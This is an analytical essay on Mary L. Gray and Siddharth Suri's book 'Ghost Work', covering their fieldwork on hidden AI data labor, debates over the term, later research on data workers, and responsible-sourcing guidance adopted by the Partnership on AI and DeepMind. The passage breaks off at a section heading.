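# Mary L. Gray's influence on the study and politics of AI data labor

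## What "Ghost Work" argued and what came before it

Mary L. Gray is an American anthropologist and media scholar who studies how everyday technology changes people's work and lives. With the computer scientist Siddharth Suri she wrote *Ghost Work: How to Stop Silicon Valley from Building a New Global Underclass* (2019), a book about the labor behind artificial intelligence (AI). Machine-learning software learns from examples that people have to prepare by tagging images, transcribing speech, and cleaning up databases. People also have to step in when the finished software fails on a hard case, and most users never learn that these workers exist.

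According to her Microsoft Research staff profile, *Mary L. Gray*, she earned her doctorate in communication in 2004 under Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist who wrote about invisible work. Gray's books before "Ghost Work" were about queer youth, many of them in rural America. Since 2012 she has worked with Microsoft Research, where Suri was also a researcher. He had run behavioral experiments on paid online volunteers for years but knew almost nothing about these people.

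At Microsoft, Gray learned that building AI takes people to label and clean data, and she asked the engineers around her who those people were. Some did not know. In The Verge's interview *How Silicon Valley's successes are fueled by an underclass of 'ghost workers'*, she said others did not want to know because they feared what they might find out about the working conditions. In the book, she and Suri quote one reply, "Why would I want to know that!?"

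### How a program hires a person

The engineers could stay ignorant because of how they hired. Around 2005 Amazon set up Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for very small paid tasks. According to Prospect's *Ghost work is taking over the world*, Amazon named it after an 18th-century chess-playing machine with a human player inside, and Jeff Bezos called the service "artificial artificial intelligence".

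The important part of MTurk is its application programming interface (API), the set of commands by which one program calls on another. Programmers normally use an API to make a processor compute something. Gray and Suri (2019) explain that MTurk's API takes only slightly different commands and passes the job to a person. The requester (whoever posts and pays for the task) writes a program that sends out a short description. A worker claims the task, often with a timer running, and submits an answer. The program checks the answer and either pays the worker or withholds payment. Because any one worker may be wrong, the requester can ask several people the same question and use the majority answer. No manager needs to be involved, and the requester sees each worker only as a string of letters and digits.

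Gray and Suri use the example of a camelback couch, which has a curved back. A search engine cannot recognize one until it has at least a few hundred pictures that people have labeled "camelback couch". A classification algorithm then checks whether the shapes in a new picture are more like those in the labeled pictures than those in other pictures. Justin, a stay-at-home father of two, was one of the people who supplied such labels. He had at most two sentences of instructions, and only seconds to claim a job before another worker took it. He didn't know what a camelback couch was, so he spent "an enormous amount of time on Google" finding out. He wasn't paid for that time, and he gave up on MTurk within a month.

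### Five years, two countries, four platforms

To find out who the Justins were, Gray, Suri and their team spent five years studying on-demand workers in the United States and India, which they describe as the two countries with the largest pools of such workers. They conducted more than 200 interviews, many of them in workers' homes, and collected tens of thousands of survey responses. They also ran dozens of behavioral experiments and analyzed workers' social networks. They learned what the work was like from the interviews and used the surveys to check whether a given story was typical.

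They chose four platforms. MTurk was the oldest of the open marketplaces, and the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) is Microsoft's internal equivalent. LeadGenius, a start-up with social aims, hired people to research sales leads, and Amara, a nonprofit, organized the captioning and translation of videos. On all four, the team found that a small "always-on" group did most of the work, a larger group of "regulars" came and went, and many "experimentalists" tried a task or two and left. Gray put the always-on group at 10 to 15 percent of workers, depending on the platform.

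Gray and Suri studied four platforms and write that their conclusions "hold broadly". Finding one pattern in four dissimilar businesses gives that claim some support, but they did not choose the four at random. They included LeadGenius and Amara partly to show how well a company could treat such workers, and they let UHRS "stand in" for the internal platforms of other large technology companies, which they did not study. According to the reader's guide on the book's website, Ghost Work (2019), more than 70 percent of UHRS workers were men, while 49 percent of LeadGenius workers were women. Nearly everyone in the book works at home. Even Kala, a mother of two in Bangalore who reached UHRS through an outsourcing company, did the work in a corner of her bedroom. The book mostly leaves out people who label data or review posts on supervised shifts in an outsourcing firm's office, as well as workers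 in every country but two.

The team recruited workers by posting paid tasks on the platforms, as FPRI's *Ghost Work in Modi's India* (2019) describes, which narrowed the sample further. That method favors people who are logged in and willing to take a survey for money, although Gray says the team also met people who had quit. The authors' independence is also open to question, because both drew salaries from Microsoft, the owner of UHRS. They did not hide the complaints against it, and the book's online bibliography, Ghost Work (2020), lists a petition asking Microsoft to treat UHRS workers fairly. Dean Jansen, co-founder of Amara, a platform the authors held up as a model, joined Gray on stage for Gray's 2019 *Ghost Work* talk at the research institute Data & Society. The fieldwork is still a strong account of home-based platform work in two countries, but it is a weaker guide to the other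 kinds of work that people have since called ghost work.

### When a job becomes ghost work

Gray and Suri first define ghost work as the "opaque world of employment" behind apps, websites and AI systems, where companies often hide the human labor on purpose. A page later they add a condition. On-demand work is "neither inherently good nor bad", but it becomes ghost work when the law leaves it undefined and the consumers who benefit from it cannot see it. On this reading, ghost work is a way of treating people, so the same captioning job could be ghost work on one platform and decent employment on another. Gray made the same point to The Verge, saying, "We're not describing a particular type of work."

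"Ghost Work" does not always use the term this way. It also refers to "ghost work platforms" and to people "doing ghost work" at LeadGenius, where it reports that conditions were good. Matt Bodie, who reviewed the book for the legal journal Jotwell, noticed that it sometimes includes platform workers of all sorts. He thought the term properly belonged to the unseen people who supply human judgment inside an algorithm.

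The looseness matters most when it comes to counting. Gray and Suri give about 20 million as the best estimate of people in ghost work, from a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center. Pew was counting American adults who had earned money from tasks "either offline or on", in the words of the Ghost Work guide, so the figure takes in a good many people who never labeled anything. The authors also cite an American estimate of 1.25 to 2.5 million, which rests mainly on Uber drivers, another of 10.7 million, and one of around 25 million for the United States and Europe together. None of them is a count of the workers behind AI. In 2019 nobody had one, and the authors concede that no tally corroborated theirs. (Later writers stretched the term further still.)

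### The last mile that keeps moving

The book's main theoretical claim is what Gray and Suri call the "paradox of automation's last mile". The last mile is the part of a job that people can do but software still cannot. When engineers try to automate a task, their software handles most cases but fails on some, so they hire people to handle the failures and produce data for the software to learn from. As the software improves, those jobs disappear. But by then someone has thought of a more ambitious use for it, which fails in new places, and the hiring starts again. Their example is content moderation, which hardly anyone needed until the web went mainstream. Social media companies then needed more of it than their filters could provide.

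*Ghost Work* traces the pattern back well before computers. In the late 1800s, textile mills in Lowell, Massachusetts, paid farm families to finish by hand the shirt pieces too delicate for the machines. The families were indispensable as well as temporary, but the mills treated them only as temporary. Gray and Suri think technology companies repeat this error, because a company that expects to automate a job next year sees little reason to make it a good job now.

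On the evidence, that second half of the argument seems stronger to me, because it attributes bad conditions to employers' expectations and holds whether or not those expectations come true.

The first half is harder to test. Gray and Suri write that the desire to eliminate human labor "always" generates new tasks for people. When The Verge asked whether better technology would end the need for human workers, Gray answered that only the specific tasks might change. No single advance in AI can refute the claim, since any new task confirms it. Her examples of what software could not do, such as following a speaker who mixes Spanish and English, describe the AI of 2019, but the paradox does not depend on them. It also doesn't specify how many new tasks appear or what they pay, both of which matter to workers.

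### Cruelty without intent, and help from strangers

Gray and Suri call what this system does to workers "algorithmic cruelty", which they define as the "thoughtless processing of human effort through APIs". They mean "thoughtless" literally, because software closes a worker's account without malice but also cannot consider an explanation. In both countries, they met people who had lost their accounts and their last payments without being given a reason or a chance to appeal.

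In a national survey that the authors ran with Pew, 30 percent of gig workers reported not getting paid at least once. The Ghost Work guide is inconsistent about this figure, attributing it to gig workers in one passage and to "those doing ghost work", a narrower group, in another. Nonpayment is also common outside platforms. The same guide cites a Freelancers Union finding that 70 percent of freelancers had at least one client who did not pay. The authors have a stronger argument in that an ordinary freelancer, unlike a ghost worker, usually has somebody to call.

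The researchers were surprised to find that platform workers called each other, because the platforms' designers had assumed workers were isolated and interchangeable. Workers swapped tips about requesters, shared ways through difficult tasks and kept one another awake while waiting for new ones. Roughly a quarter of MTurk workers in the two countries had come to the site through a friend. Kala, who did not know the slang, asked her teenage sons whether an English phrase was indecent. Gray and Suri found that the people who lasted on the platforms were those who had others to rely on, and they argue that companies profit from these networks without knowing it.

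### What the authors wanted done

Their reforms start from that finding. The MacArthur Foundation's *About Mary's Work* counts ten technical and policy recommendations in the book. A platform could carry out some of them by itself: tools that let workers talk and collaborate, and a reputation that workers can take to their next platform. Kirkus Reviews also mentions shared workspace that companies would pay for. The authors used LeadGenius, which had a minimum wage, mentors and a route to full-time jobs, as evidence that a business could survive while doing such things.

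Other proposals need governments or organized labor. Gray and Suri wanted penalties for employers who misclassify workers or fail to pay them, a safety net that does not depend on where or how long a person works, and a legal definition of employment that no longer centers on the full-time job. They also proposed that unions, or similar bodies, match workers with jobs and settle pay disputes. Bodie, a specialist in employment law, found the new definition vague and called the superficiality "frustrating". He pointed out that American wage law already covers anyone whom an employer will "suffer or permit to work", and that Gray and Suri could have started there. Who would pay for the safety net is also unsettled. Gray told The Verge that companies should supply a baseline of provisions to everyone of working age, and in the same answer made a business case for universal health care as a public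 good.

### Who had been there before

Gray and Suri call their work "the first book to illuminate ghost work's role in building artificial intelligence". That claim is hard to dispute because they coined the term "ghost work" themselves. They also write that when they began, in 2013, "the only people in the conversation" were economists, computer scientists and businesspeople, all of them interested in efficiency. The record does not support this second claim.

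Lilly Irani and Six Silberman had by then built Turkopticon, a website and browser add-on that lets MTurk workers rate requesters on things like fairness and speed of payment. In 2013 they published a paper about it, *Turkopticon: Interrupting Worker Invisibility in Amazon Mechanical Turk*, at a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They argued that the method of using people as computing power relied on keeping workers out of sight, and they described workers helping one another. Two of the central themes of *Ghost Work* were therefore in print six years before the book. The book's pairing of the United States and India also had a precedent. Its bibliography lists a 2012 study by Judd Antin and Aaron Shaw of why people in those two countries worked on MTurk.

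Sarah T. Roberts had meanwhile studied people paid to remove violent and obscene posts, work she called "commercial content moderation". According to The Nation's *What's Life Like for the Content Moderator?*, Adrian Chen drew on her research for a magazine story about the job's psychological toll. Roberts's book, *Behind the Screen*, came out in 2019, the same year as *Ghost Work*. It is based on interviews with moderators, according to LSE's *Book Review*.

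The work also already had several names. Gray and Suri report that businesses called it "crowdsourcing", "crowdwork" and "microwork", while computer scientists used "human computation". "Microwork" describes the size of the task and doesn't imply that the worker is hidden. In 2014 Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi proposed "heteromation" for systems that assign essential tasks to people at little or no cost and leave the profit with the system's owner. They published a book on the idea in 2017. Heteromation is broader than ghost work because it includes unpaid users as well as paid workers.

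*Ghost Work* has a narrower but still respectable claim to be first. Irani and Silberman had written papers and software, Roberts had written about moderation, and Ekbia and Nardi had written mainly theory. None of them had produced a book of fieldwork on people who label data and fill in for AI across several platforms. Gillian Tett of the *Financial Times* was about right when she called it "one of the first in-depth on the ground studies" in an endorsement on the book's website.

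### Gray after 2019

In October 2020 the MacArthur Foundation awarded Gray a fellowship for research on how the digital economy transforms labor, identity and human rights. She told Bloom Magazine, in *Informatics Prof Is IU's 7th MacArthur Fellow*, that she would spend the money on work she had begun during the COVID-19 pandemic. Since then her focus has moved from the people who make data for AI to the people whom data describe. In her Aspen Institute essay *The Future of Workers and AI*, Gray argues that workers should control the records of what they do on the job and bargain over them collectively, before employers use them for surveillance. Her model is a group of community health organizations in California that are designing trusts to hold their own data. She also leads Project Resolve, which a 2026 speaker's biography for DIA describes as an effort to build similar community-run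 systems for patient groups' health data.

Because so much work on hidden data workers preceded *Ghost Work*, a later article or campaign about them may not reflect Gray's influence at all. It could as easily have come from Irani's or Roberts's work, or from a reporter's own investigation. Four kinds of evidence can establish Gray's influence: a writer uses "ghost work" and credits Gray and Suri with the phrase, as Prospect does; an author cites the book for a fact or an argument; researchers build a study or a project on its findings; or Gray herself took part, as an adviser, speaker or co-author. A project built on the findings is stronger evidence than a credit for the phrase, because it shows that somebody acted on the findings and not just that the phrase spread.

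## How the name spread and the dispute over invisibility

The press at first treated "ghost work" as a phrase belonging to two authors. Angela Chen interviewed Gray for The Verge on May 13, 2019, the month the book came out. Gray told her she would be "hard-pressed" to find a business selling itself as AI that had never relied heavily on ghost work. Karen Hao (2019) interviewed Gray for MIT Technology Review at the end of the same month, in *The AI gig economy is coming for you*. In August the BBC ran a feature called *The 'ghost work' powering tech magic*, putting the term in quotation marks as editors do when readers may not know it.

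Some writers dropped the quotation marks around the term almost immediately. In its June 5 issue, the New Statesman (2019) described ghost workers as doing "the mundane jobs that our economy was supposed to automate". One of its examples was Expensify, a business expenses app. In 2017 the company admitted that people hired through MTurk were transcribing receipts it claimed to process with "smartscan technology".

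The phrase "ghost work" stayed tied to Gray's name mainly in interviews and discussions she took part in. Microsoft's list of her press coverage includes an El País interview with "ghost workers" in the headline. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Robots are Coming, but We'll Still Have a Global Digital Underclass*, written after a 2021 discussion with her, refers to "what Gray calls 'ghost work.'" In August 2022 the TED Radio Hour gave Gray, by then a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research, a segment on the invisible "ghost" workforce. Elsewhere the phrase became an ordinary noun. The abstract of David Nemer and André Sobral's *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (2025), for example, lists "ghost workers, crowdworkers, and microtaskers" side by side. Nemer and Sobral take their framework from Ekbia and Nardi's older theory, so they use "ghost worker" only as one of several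 terms for a kind of worker.

More recent headlines tend to use other words than "ghost". None of the four here contains it, though four are too few to establish a trend. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report, has "invisible labellers" in its summary line. Jason Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, covered Kenya's Data Labelers Association for 404 Media under a headline about "the workers who train AI". The subtitle of The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) uses "data workers". Nermeen Shaikh (2026), in *Exploited Data Workers Are "the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself"*, presented a sociologist's charge that AI companies deliberately make workers in the Global South invisible. These articles share Gray's theme of concealment, but Irani and Silberman wrote about it before she did, so the theme alone is weak evidence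 of her influence.

Some publications use both names. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, has "U.S. Data Workers" in its subtitle. The report uses "ghost" to attract readers but calls the people "data workers" in its main text.

### Three definitions and four workers

Gray helped widen the phrase's meaning as it spread. The book's stricter definition requires both that the law leave the job undefined and that the consumers who benefit be unable to see it. The Ghost Work guide, published the same summer, instead describes "labor conditions that fail to see or intentionally devalue people's collective contributions". That wording doesn't require software, so it would include a hospital cleaner's work.

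Gray described ghost work more narrowly to MIT Technology Review. She said a job "arguably becomes ghost work" when the seller's pitch is that no humans are involved. This is close to a second definition, in which ghost work is work done by a person that the customer believes a machine did.

The third comes from the labor researchers Adrienne Williams and Milagros Miceli. Their *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (2023) credits the term "ghost work" to Gray and Suri and defines it as the undervalued human labor of developing and maintaining the automation of websites and apps. They include people who work through MTurk and the staff of "specialized companies like Sama", an outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. They also include users who check or improve AI systems, usually for no pay.

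The three definitions disagree about some fairly ordinary cases. (A captcha is the small puzzle that a website sets to check that a visitor is human.)

| Worker | Gray and Suri: unseen by consumers and undefined in law | Customer believes a machine did the work | Williams and Miceli: undervalued labor behind automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler on MTurk | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Salaried moderator in a Nairobi office | Unseen, but the law recognizes the job | Only if users credit a filter | Yes |
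| Remote operator behind an "automatic" shop | Depends on the contract | Yes | Yes |
| User solving a captcha | No | Doubtful | Yes |

A definition based on the customer's mistaken belief fits people who stand in for AI better than people who train it, though labelers ought to be the easy case. Someone who searches for a camelback couch correctly thinks that software picked out the picture, but doesn't know that Justin and others labeled the earlier pictures from which the software learned. The definition fits captcha users poorly for the same reason.

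The book gives reasons both for and against calling the Nairobi moderator a ghost worker. Gray and Suri use content moderation as a leading example of ghost work, and Kala got her tasks through an outsourcing company, so working for such a firm doesn't rule anyone out. But Kala worked at home and could seldom find more than 15 hours of tasks a week. Gray and Suri also describe a field dominated by freelance and contingent arrangements with "no established, legal status", whereas a moderator with a salary, a supervisor and a shift has a legal status, even if the job is bad.

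Whether the shop operator qualifies depends on the same distinction. The book's nearest equivalent is Ayesha, a worker in Hyderabad who compares two photographs of an Uber driver after he has shaved off his beard, while his passenger waits in Chicago. Gray and Suri did not observe this exchange but imagined it from time spent with Ayesha and workers like her. The intermediary platform, CrowdFlower, pays her by the task, so she meets both conditions. Williams and Miceli describe people in Madagascar who work day and night shifts watching security-camera feeds for a company that sells the cameras as AI. If those people are regular employees, the book's stricter test excludes them, although the deception is more complete than in Ayesha's case.

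Williams and Miceli's definition covers all four workers and others too. They also discuss Amazon delivery drivers, whose vans carry cameras made by Netradyne. The cameras penalize drivers for things like yawning, and the footage trains the system that watches them, which Williams and Miceli count as a second, unpaid job. The exploitation may well be real in every case, but a definition that covers both a moderator sorting images of murder and someone clicking on traffic lights does little to distinguish between cases that need very different remedies.

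### The case for exposure

The boundary matters because an argument for reform depends on the claim that companies hide the workers. In this argument, the concealment keeps consumers and lawmakers from acting on the workers' behalf and makes it hard for the workers to act for themselves, so exposing the work should improve it.

There is good evidence that companies hide workers. In Bangladesh, Rahman and Sultana (*'Ghostcrafting AI'*, 2025) found clients who made freelancers sign nondisclosure agreements, barred them from showing finished work in their portfolios, and sometimes threatened legal action if they claimed authorship. Williams and Miceli write that start-ups under pressure from investors hire people to impersonate chatbots. They also cite an investment firm's survey of 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies, which found no evidence of AI in 40 percent of them. They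 take this as a sign of hidden labor, which is less convincing, because a start-up without AI may just have ordinary software and exaggerated marketing.

Work can be concealed without anyone intending to hide it. For *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Yifan Miller spent a year in a robotics lab and attended industry conferences. At one conference, a humanoid robot hugged a speaker on stage while an operator with a virtual-reality headset, deliberately kept out of the audience's sight, steered it. The lab's engineers, however, left repairs that could take two weeks out of their public story partly because they found them too dull to mention.

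The second premise, that hiding prevents action, combines a claim about outsiders with a claim about workers. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports Gray's view that a workforce is hard to protect when consumers cannot see it. As for the workers, Gray told MIT Technology Review that textile workers could organize because they were in the same building and could see that "This isn't just happening to me." In the book, she and Suri write that platform workers lack a shared work site, hours and professional identity, all of which help people organize. They add that requesters can usually find someone who will do a task for less.

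But most of those obstacles come from distance and competition. A consumer in Chicago may learn from a newspaper exposé that Ayesha exists, but that does not put Ayesha in touch with other workers or stop someone from underbidding her. The claim about organizing is an argument for letting workers find one another, which is a different reform from telling the public about them.

The conclusion that exposure should help therefore depends mostly on consumers and lawmakers. Gray and Suri want "truth in advertising" wherever people do work that looks automated, and they compare AI with food and clothing, whose producers already face questions about labor. The comparison is not entirely encouraging, since shoppers have known about sweatshops for decades and still buy clothes made in them. Lawmakers have been somewhat more responsive. In 2023, after a series of press investigations, members of the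 US Congress wrote to AI companies about data workers' conditions.

### Invisible to whom?

In *Interrupting Invisibility in a Global World*, Noopur Raval (2021) questioned the term "invisible labor," which she observed had come to cover everything from online piecework to Uber driving and food delivery. Yet customers can see the courier who hands them their food. In *Tech Labor*, their introduction to the magazine forum that carried the essay, Avle and Fox summarize Raval's challenge as asking whose labor is rendered invisible and whom the talk of invisibility serves.

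*Ghost Work* contains some of the best material for asking to whom this work is invisible. Kumuda, a mother of two in Chennai, earned about $350 a month, mostly on MTurk, which made her the highest earner in her town. Her husband's family had doubted that anyone could make money alone with a laptop in a back corner of the house, but they changed their minds when her income passed her husband's. Her neighbors could see her work, but requesters in another time zone could not.

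For some workers, invisibility was part of the appeal. Lakshya, a mechanical engineer in Delhi, lost the use of his legs in a rickshaw accident, and employers turned him down for at least a year. He then worked on UHRS, where nobody could see his disability, and put in almost 200 hours in one month. Gray and Suri acknowledge that a requester who sees only a string of characters can forget that it stands for a person, but also cannot easily discriminate against that person. In Bangladesh, Rahman and Sultana met freelancers who hid on purpose, posing as Americans by using borrowed identity documents and software that disguised their location.

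Consumers can learn that people did the work without learning which people. This kind of exposure is safe for Lakshya and is all that truth in advertising requires, so Raval's challenge does not defeat the book's demand in this form. It would defeat a campaign that showed workers' names and faces to their requesters, which would not be safe for Lakshya.

Williams and Miceli accept that exposure is useful and deny that it is sufficient. "But visibility is certainly not enough," they write, after a year in which the press had covered exploited data workers at length. They want governments to enforce international labor standards and workers to have channels for complaint and a part in decisions. They also want users to be able to refuse to help train AI, or to seek payment for it. (They have a further argument about employers who pay less in poorer countries.)

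*Ghost Work* doesn't claim otherwise. Most of the reforms it proposes, from penalties for nonpayment to portable reputations, would be worth having even if every consumer already knew about the workers. Matt Bodie's review for Jotwell also mentions a "good work code" for platforms and the possibility of a universal basic income. Gray told MIT Technology Review that people are valuable for being available to work on demand, and that besides health care, their safety net should include paid time off, places to work, colleagues and continuing education.

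The objection does expose a weakness in the book, which is clearer about what companies and governments should do than about who could make them do it. Williams and Miceli emphasize organizers more because they think employers' power and greed cause the harm. The reforms also fit some ghost workers better than others. Benefits that follow a freelancer from platform to platform would help Justin or Kala, but the Nairobi moderator already has a work site and an employer. Her problems are the material she has to look at and the low pay.

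### Scholars who kept the name

Claartje ter Hoeven of Utrecht University named her five-year project, GHOSTWORK, after the book. The project has a grant from the European Research Council. According to WageIndicator Foundation's *Ghostwork*, an account of an interview with her from early 2025, it extends Gray and Suri's research to Europe and focuses on how working conditions affect well-being. This is the clearest case of influence among the later work described here, because a research team designed a study around what the book had left undone.

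The team posted a short survey as a microtask on several platforms, and more than 5,000 people completed it. Ter Hoeven sorted them into four types. "Explorers" (73.48 percent) do the work occasionally, and some of the older ones treat it rather like the phone game Candy Crush. "Enthusiasts" (10.46 percent) are also new to platforms but tend to be older and better off, and do not seem to need the money. "Supplementers" (8.08 percent) top up an inadequate income. "Dependents" (7.98 percent) live mainly on data work and suffer most from its conditions.

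These percentages count people, not tasks, so they don't show that most ghost work is done as a hobby. Gray and Suri also found a small core of "always-on" workers who, according to the guide to their book, do 80 percent of the tasks. Ter Hoeven grouped workers by motive, not hours, so the workers she classes as dependent may not be the same kind of people as Gray's core. If they are, a twelfth of the workforce could be doing most of the work.

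Her team also conducted 137 face-to-face interviews, which support the book's more surprising finding that people choose this work for reasons besides money. Across the four platforms Gray and Suri studied, between 29 and 54 percent of workers gave self-improvement or independence as their main motive. Many of ter Hoeven's interviewees said they would rather answer to an algorithm than to a human manager. One was a migrant in Germany who had worked for a series of nasty bosses, and another was a neuroscientist whose illness had forced her out of her university job.

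The interviewees mostly said they didn't miss having colleagues. Then the team brought six of them, none of whom had ever met another data worker, together for a documentary, and they began complaining, swapping experiences and gaining confidence. A filmed meeting of six people is weak evidence, but it fits the view that workers gain more from contact with one another than from visibility to consumers.

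Yet ter Hoeven has doubts about the name of her own project. "Ghostwork is a catchy term," she said, but in science "these days we prefer to call it 'datawork'". "Ghostwork" remained in use for the grant, the documentary and a public webinar in March 2025.

Rahman and Sultana, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, adapted the name instead. They coined "ghostcrafting AI" to stress that hidden workers have skills as well as grievances, and present the idea as an extension of Gray and Suri's. Over eight months in Dhaka and Jashore, they interviewed 34 people and spent almost 60 hours watching classes at training centers. Workers rented computers in cyber-cafés, copied the profiles of successful sellers and followed YouTube tutorials in languages they barely knew. To avoid a platform's fees, some hid their WhatsApp numbers in images so that clients could contact them directly.

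The tactics are new, but mutual help was already a central finding of *Ghost Work*, and researchers who recruit through training centers are likely to meet people who are learning together. The title also uses "AI" loosely. Only 15 of the 34 participants had done data annotation, while 14 were web developers and 14 did graphic design (many had several jobs). Rahman and Sultana describe Bangladeshi online freelancing vividly, but some of what they call ghostcrafting has no obvious connection to an AI system.

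### The move to "data work"

Julián Posada of Yale starts from a different tradition. His *Platform Extractivism* (2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, and relates their work to a long history of foreigners taking the region's resources. An excerpt in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) begins with a couple who lost their livelihoods in Colombia during the pandemic and went home to Venezuela. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on a labeling platform called Hive and earned 18 cents. Soon the whole family was labeling roads, groceries and warehouses, and in December 2020 they made $20 in one day. A few months later they could no longer earn the $5 a week they needed to withdraw their pay.

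Posada calls these people data workers, and Gray does not come up in their story. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), the interviewer introduces the book with the phrase "invisible labor", which Miller also uses for what happens in the robotics lab. Posada and Miller share a subject with Gray, but neither is good evidence of her influence, because Posada names Latin American critical thought as his inspiration and Miller's account of the demonstrations comes from fieldwork.

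Ter Hoeven gave no reason for researchers' preference, but the four test cases suggest one. "Data work" describes what a person does, so it can cover a freelancer at home and an employee in an office, whether or not consumers can see them. People can also use the name for themselves. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project that spans nine countries, data workers investigate their own workplaces and publish the results as essays, comics and films. The word "ghost" poorly describes workers who sign such reports.

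However, the newer term, "data worker," does not convey the deception. It is an odd name for the operator who made the robot hug the speaker, because the operator's job was to stay out of sight and did not involve labeling or checking anything for the audience that day.

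## The AI supply chain and who answers for its workers

When a data worker goes unpaid, each company involved can say that another is responsible. Gray and Suri illustrate this problem with the example of Ayesha, the worker in Hyderabad who checks an Uber driver's photograph. They describe Uber and CrowdFlower, the platform that passes her the job, as "two links in a growing supply chain".

The chain starts with Real-Time ID Check, a feature Uber introduced in 2016 that compares a driver's selfie with the photo on file. Sam, the driver, has shaved off his beard, so the software flags his account and will suspend it unless a person confirms his identity. Uber sends the request to CrowdFlower, where Ayesha accepts it. She earns nothing if the timer on her screen runs out. If she answers in time, Uber pays someone else, also through CrowdFlower's API, to review her answer. CrowdFlower processes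 her payment within minutes if the answer passes. If it fails, she gets no money and has no real way to complain. Gray and Suri write that such exchanges decide one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day.

Ayesha can stop Sam from working by clicking the wrong button in the few seconds she has, but she has almost no power over her own terms. Uber requires the check and, as the requester, can refuse her work. CrowdFlower runs the timer and the payments, and its software gives her no way to explain her side. Because platforms earn their fees from buyers, Gray and Suri warn that platforms can become "silent business partners" of the companies looking for workers. The passenger's fare helps pay for the check, but she doesn't know it happens.

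Gray and Suri use the comparison with "our food, clothes, and computers" to argue for honest advertising and for making the companies behind digital content answer to workers as well as consumers. On this view, Uber has a duty to Ayesha even though it never hired her in the ordinary sense.

The case against Uber is in one respect stronger than the case against a clothing brand. A brand buys shirts from a factory, which decides what to pay its workers, whereas Uber pays for Ayesha's individual answer and arranges the review that determines whether she gets the money. But her working conditions are harder to inspect than a factory's, because she works at her kitchen table and may do tasks for a dozen companies in a day. The book's introduction also leaves open what a conscientious buyer should do.

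### Advice for the buyer

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Microsoft and other technology companies founded in 2016, tried to answer that question. According to its *Responsible Sourcing Across the Data Supply Line*, Gray opened the nonprofit's workshops on the subject in the fall of 2020. She led a conversation with Dean Jansen and Aleli Alcala of the captioning platform Amara about better ways to employ on-demand workers.

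The five workshops contributed to the Partnership on AI's white paper *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021). The acknowledgments credit Gray with "invaluable guidance, expertise, and generosity", and the first note cites *Ghost Work* for the precarious conditions that data workers face. A later note cites a 2018 paper by Ming Yin, Suri and Gray on the value of flexibility in crowdwork. This second citation shows Gray's influence more clearly because it supports a specific recommendation, that clients let workers choose when and how to complete a task.

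More than 30 people attended the workshops. The Partnership names 14 of them, including a policy researcher from OpenAI, an engineer from the BBC, managers from the outsourcing firms Sama and CloudFactory, and Milagros Miceli. More than half came from organizations that supply data work or software for it. None of the 14 is described as a data worker, and the Partnership relied on published research for much of what it knew about workers' experience.

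The white paper is for clients, the product managers, developers and data scientists who buy the labor. The Partnership accepted that lawmakers, unions and investors also had a role, but it reasoned that clients' everyday decisions often determine what the work is like. Vague instructions, for example, lead to rejected answers, and on a platform a rejection can cost a worker the fee and lower the rating that brings in other jobs. The Partnership therefore advised clients to test their instructions on a small group first and to time how long the task takes, including the reading. One way to set a deadline, it suggested, was to add "a generous buffer" to the slowest time in this pilot. If Uber had done this, Ayesha would have been much less likely to run out of time.

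How much a client can see depends on how it buys. The Partnership distinguished four models:

- An in-house team consists of the client's own employees or contractors.
- A managed service provider finds, trains and supervises workers for the client, and may itself use subcontractors or a platform.
- A self-service crowdsourcing platform, such as MTurk, connects the client with workers who are usually independent contractors.
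- Automated and synthetic methods use software to label data or generate it, usually alongside people.

Ayesha's case involves a platform, where the buyer at least knows it is dealing with a crowd. A client of a managed provider may not know who employs the workers or on what terms, and the Partnership raised the possibility of unauthorized subcontracting. Its guidance thus covers the outsourcing offices that Gray and Suri mostly left out. The guidance calls the work "data enrichment," a term companies in the business already used to sell their services. Although Gray helped shape the guidance, her term "ghost work" appears in it only in the title of her book.

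### One company's rules

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was the first company to work with the Partnership on putting the paper into practice. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022) describes the work. It is an insider's account, since Sonam Jindal had also been the white paper's lead editor. DeepMind already had an ethics committee for research on human subjects, but the committee's rules were a poor fit for paid labeling because they assumed that participants could leave freely and that their payment didn't depend on completing a task successfully.

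DeepMind and the Partnership wrote two pages of guidelines on pay (including a local living wage), pilots, the choice of workers, instructions and communication. Teams that wanted to use data workers had to submit their plans to reviewers from departments including legal and security. Teams could argue for exceptions to most of the guidelines, but not to the living wage or the requirement that workers have a way to reach the researchers. DeepMind also prohibited mass rejections without a reason and committed to paying workers for their time unless there was clear evidence of fraud. Under these rules, Ayesha would still have been paid after an honest mistake, and she could have contacted the researchers.

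One objection is that voluntary guidance changes little, because the companies that most need it can ignore it and the Partnership cannot audit companies. Even an article about work with the Partnership, CSR.dk's *The Supply Chain Risk You Didn't Know About*, calls existing regulatory and private-sector approaches "insufficient". DeepMind was also an unusually easy case because, as Jindal acknowledges, its experience with research ethics probably made a second review process easier to set up.

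Some of DeepMind's researchers worried about the cost and the extra time. Its leaders concluded that clear rules would save time and produce better data, which is a good argument unless the buyer will accept cheap, careless labels. Some of the platforms told DeepMind only which country a worker lived in, although living wages vary widely within countries, and some made it hard to contact workers.

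DeepMind, however, went beyond publishing principles by changing its approval process and making two of the requirements compulsory. The teams who tried the new process were generally positive about it, but they were buying the data work, not doing it. Jindal concedes that the effect on workers was difficult to assess, and the Partnership still hoped to get feedback from them. The OECD listed the case in an international catalogue as *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (2023), which makes the example easier to find but doesn't show that anybody copied it. The case is good evidence that Gray's work influenced a company's purchasing rules through a white paper she advised on, but it doesn't yet show that any workers earned more.

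### Eight lawmakers and nine companies

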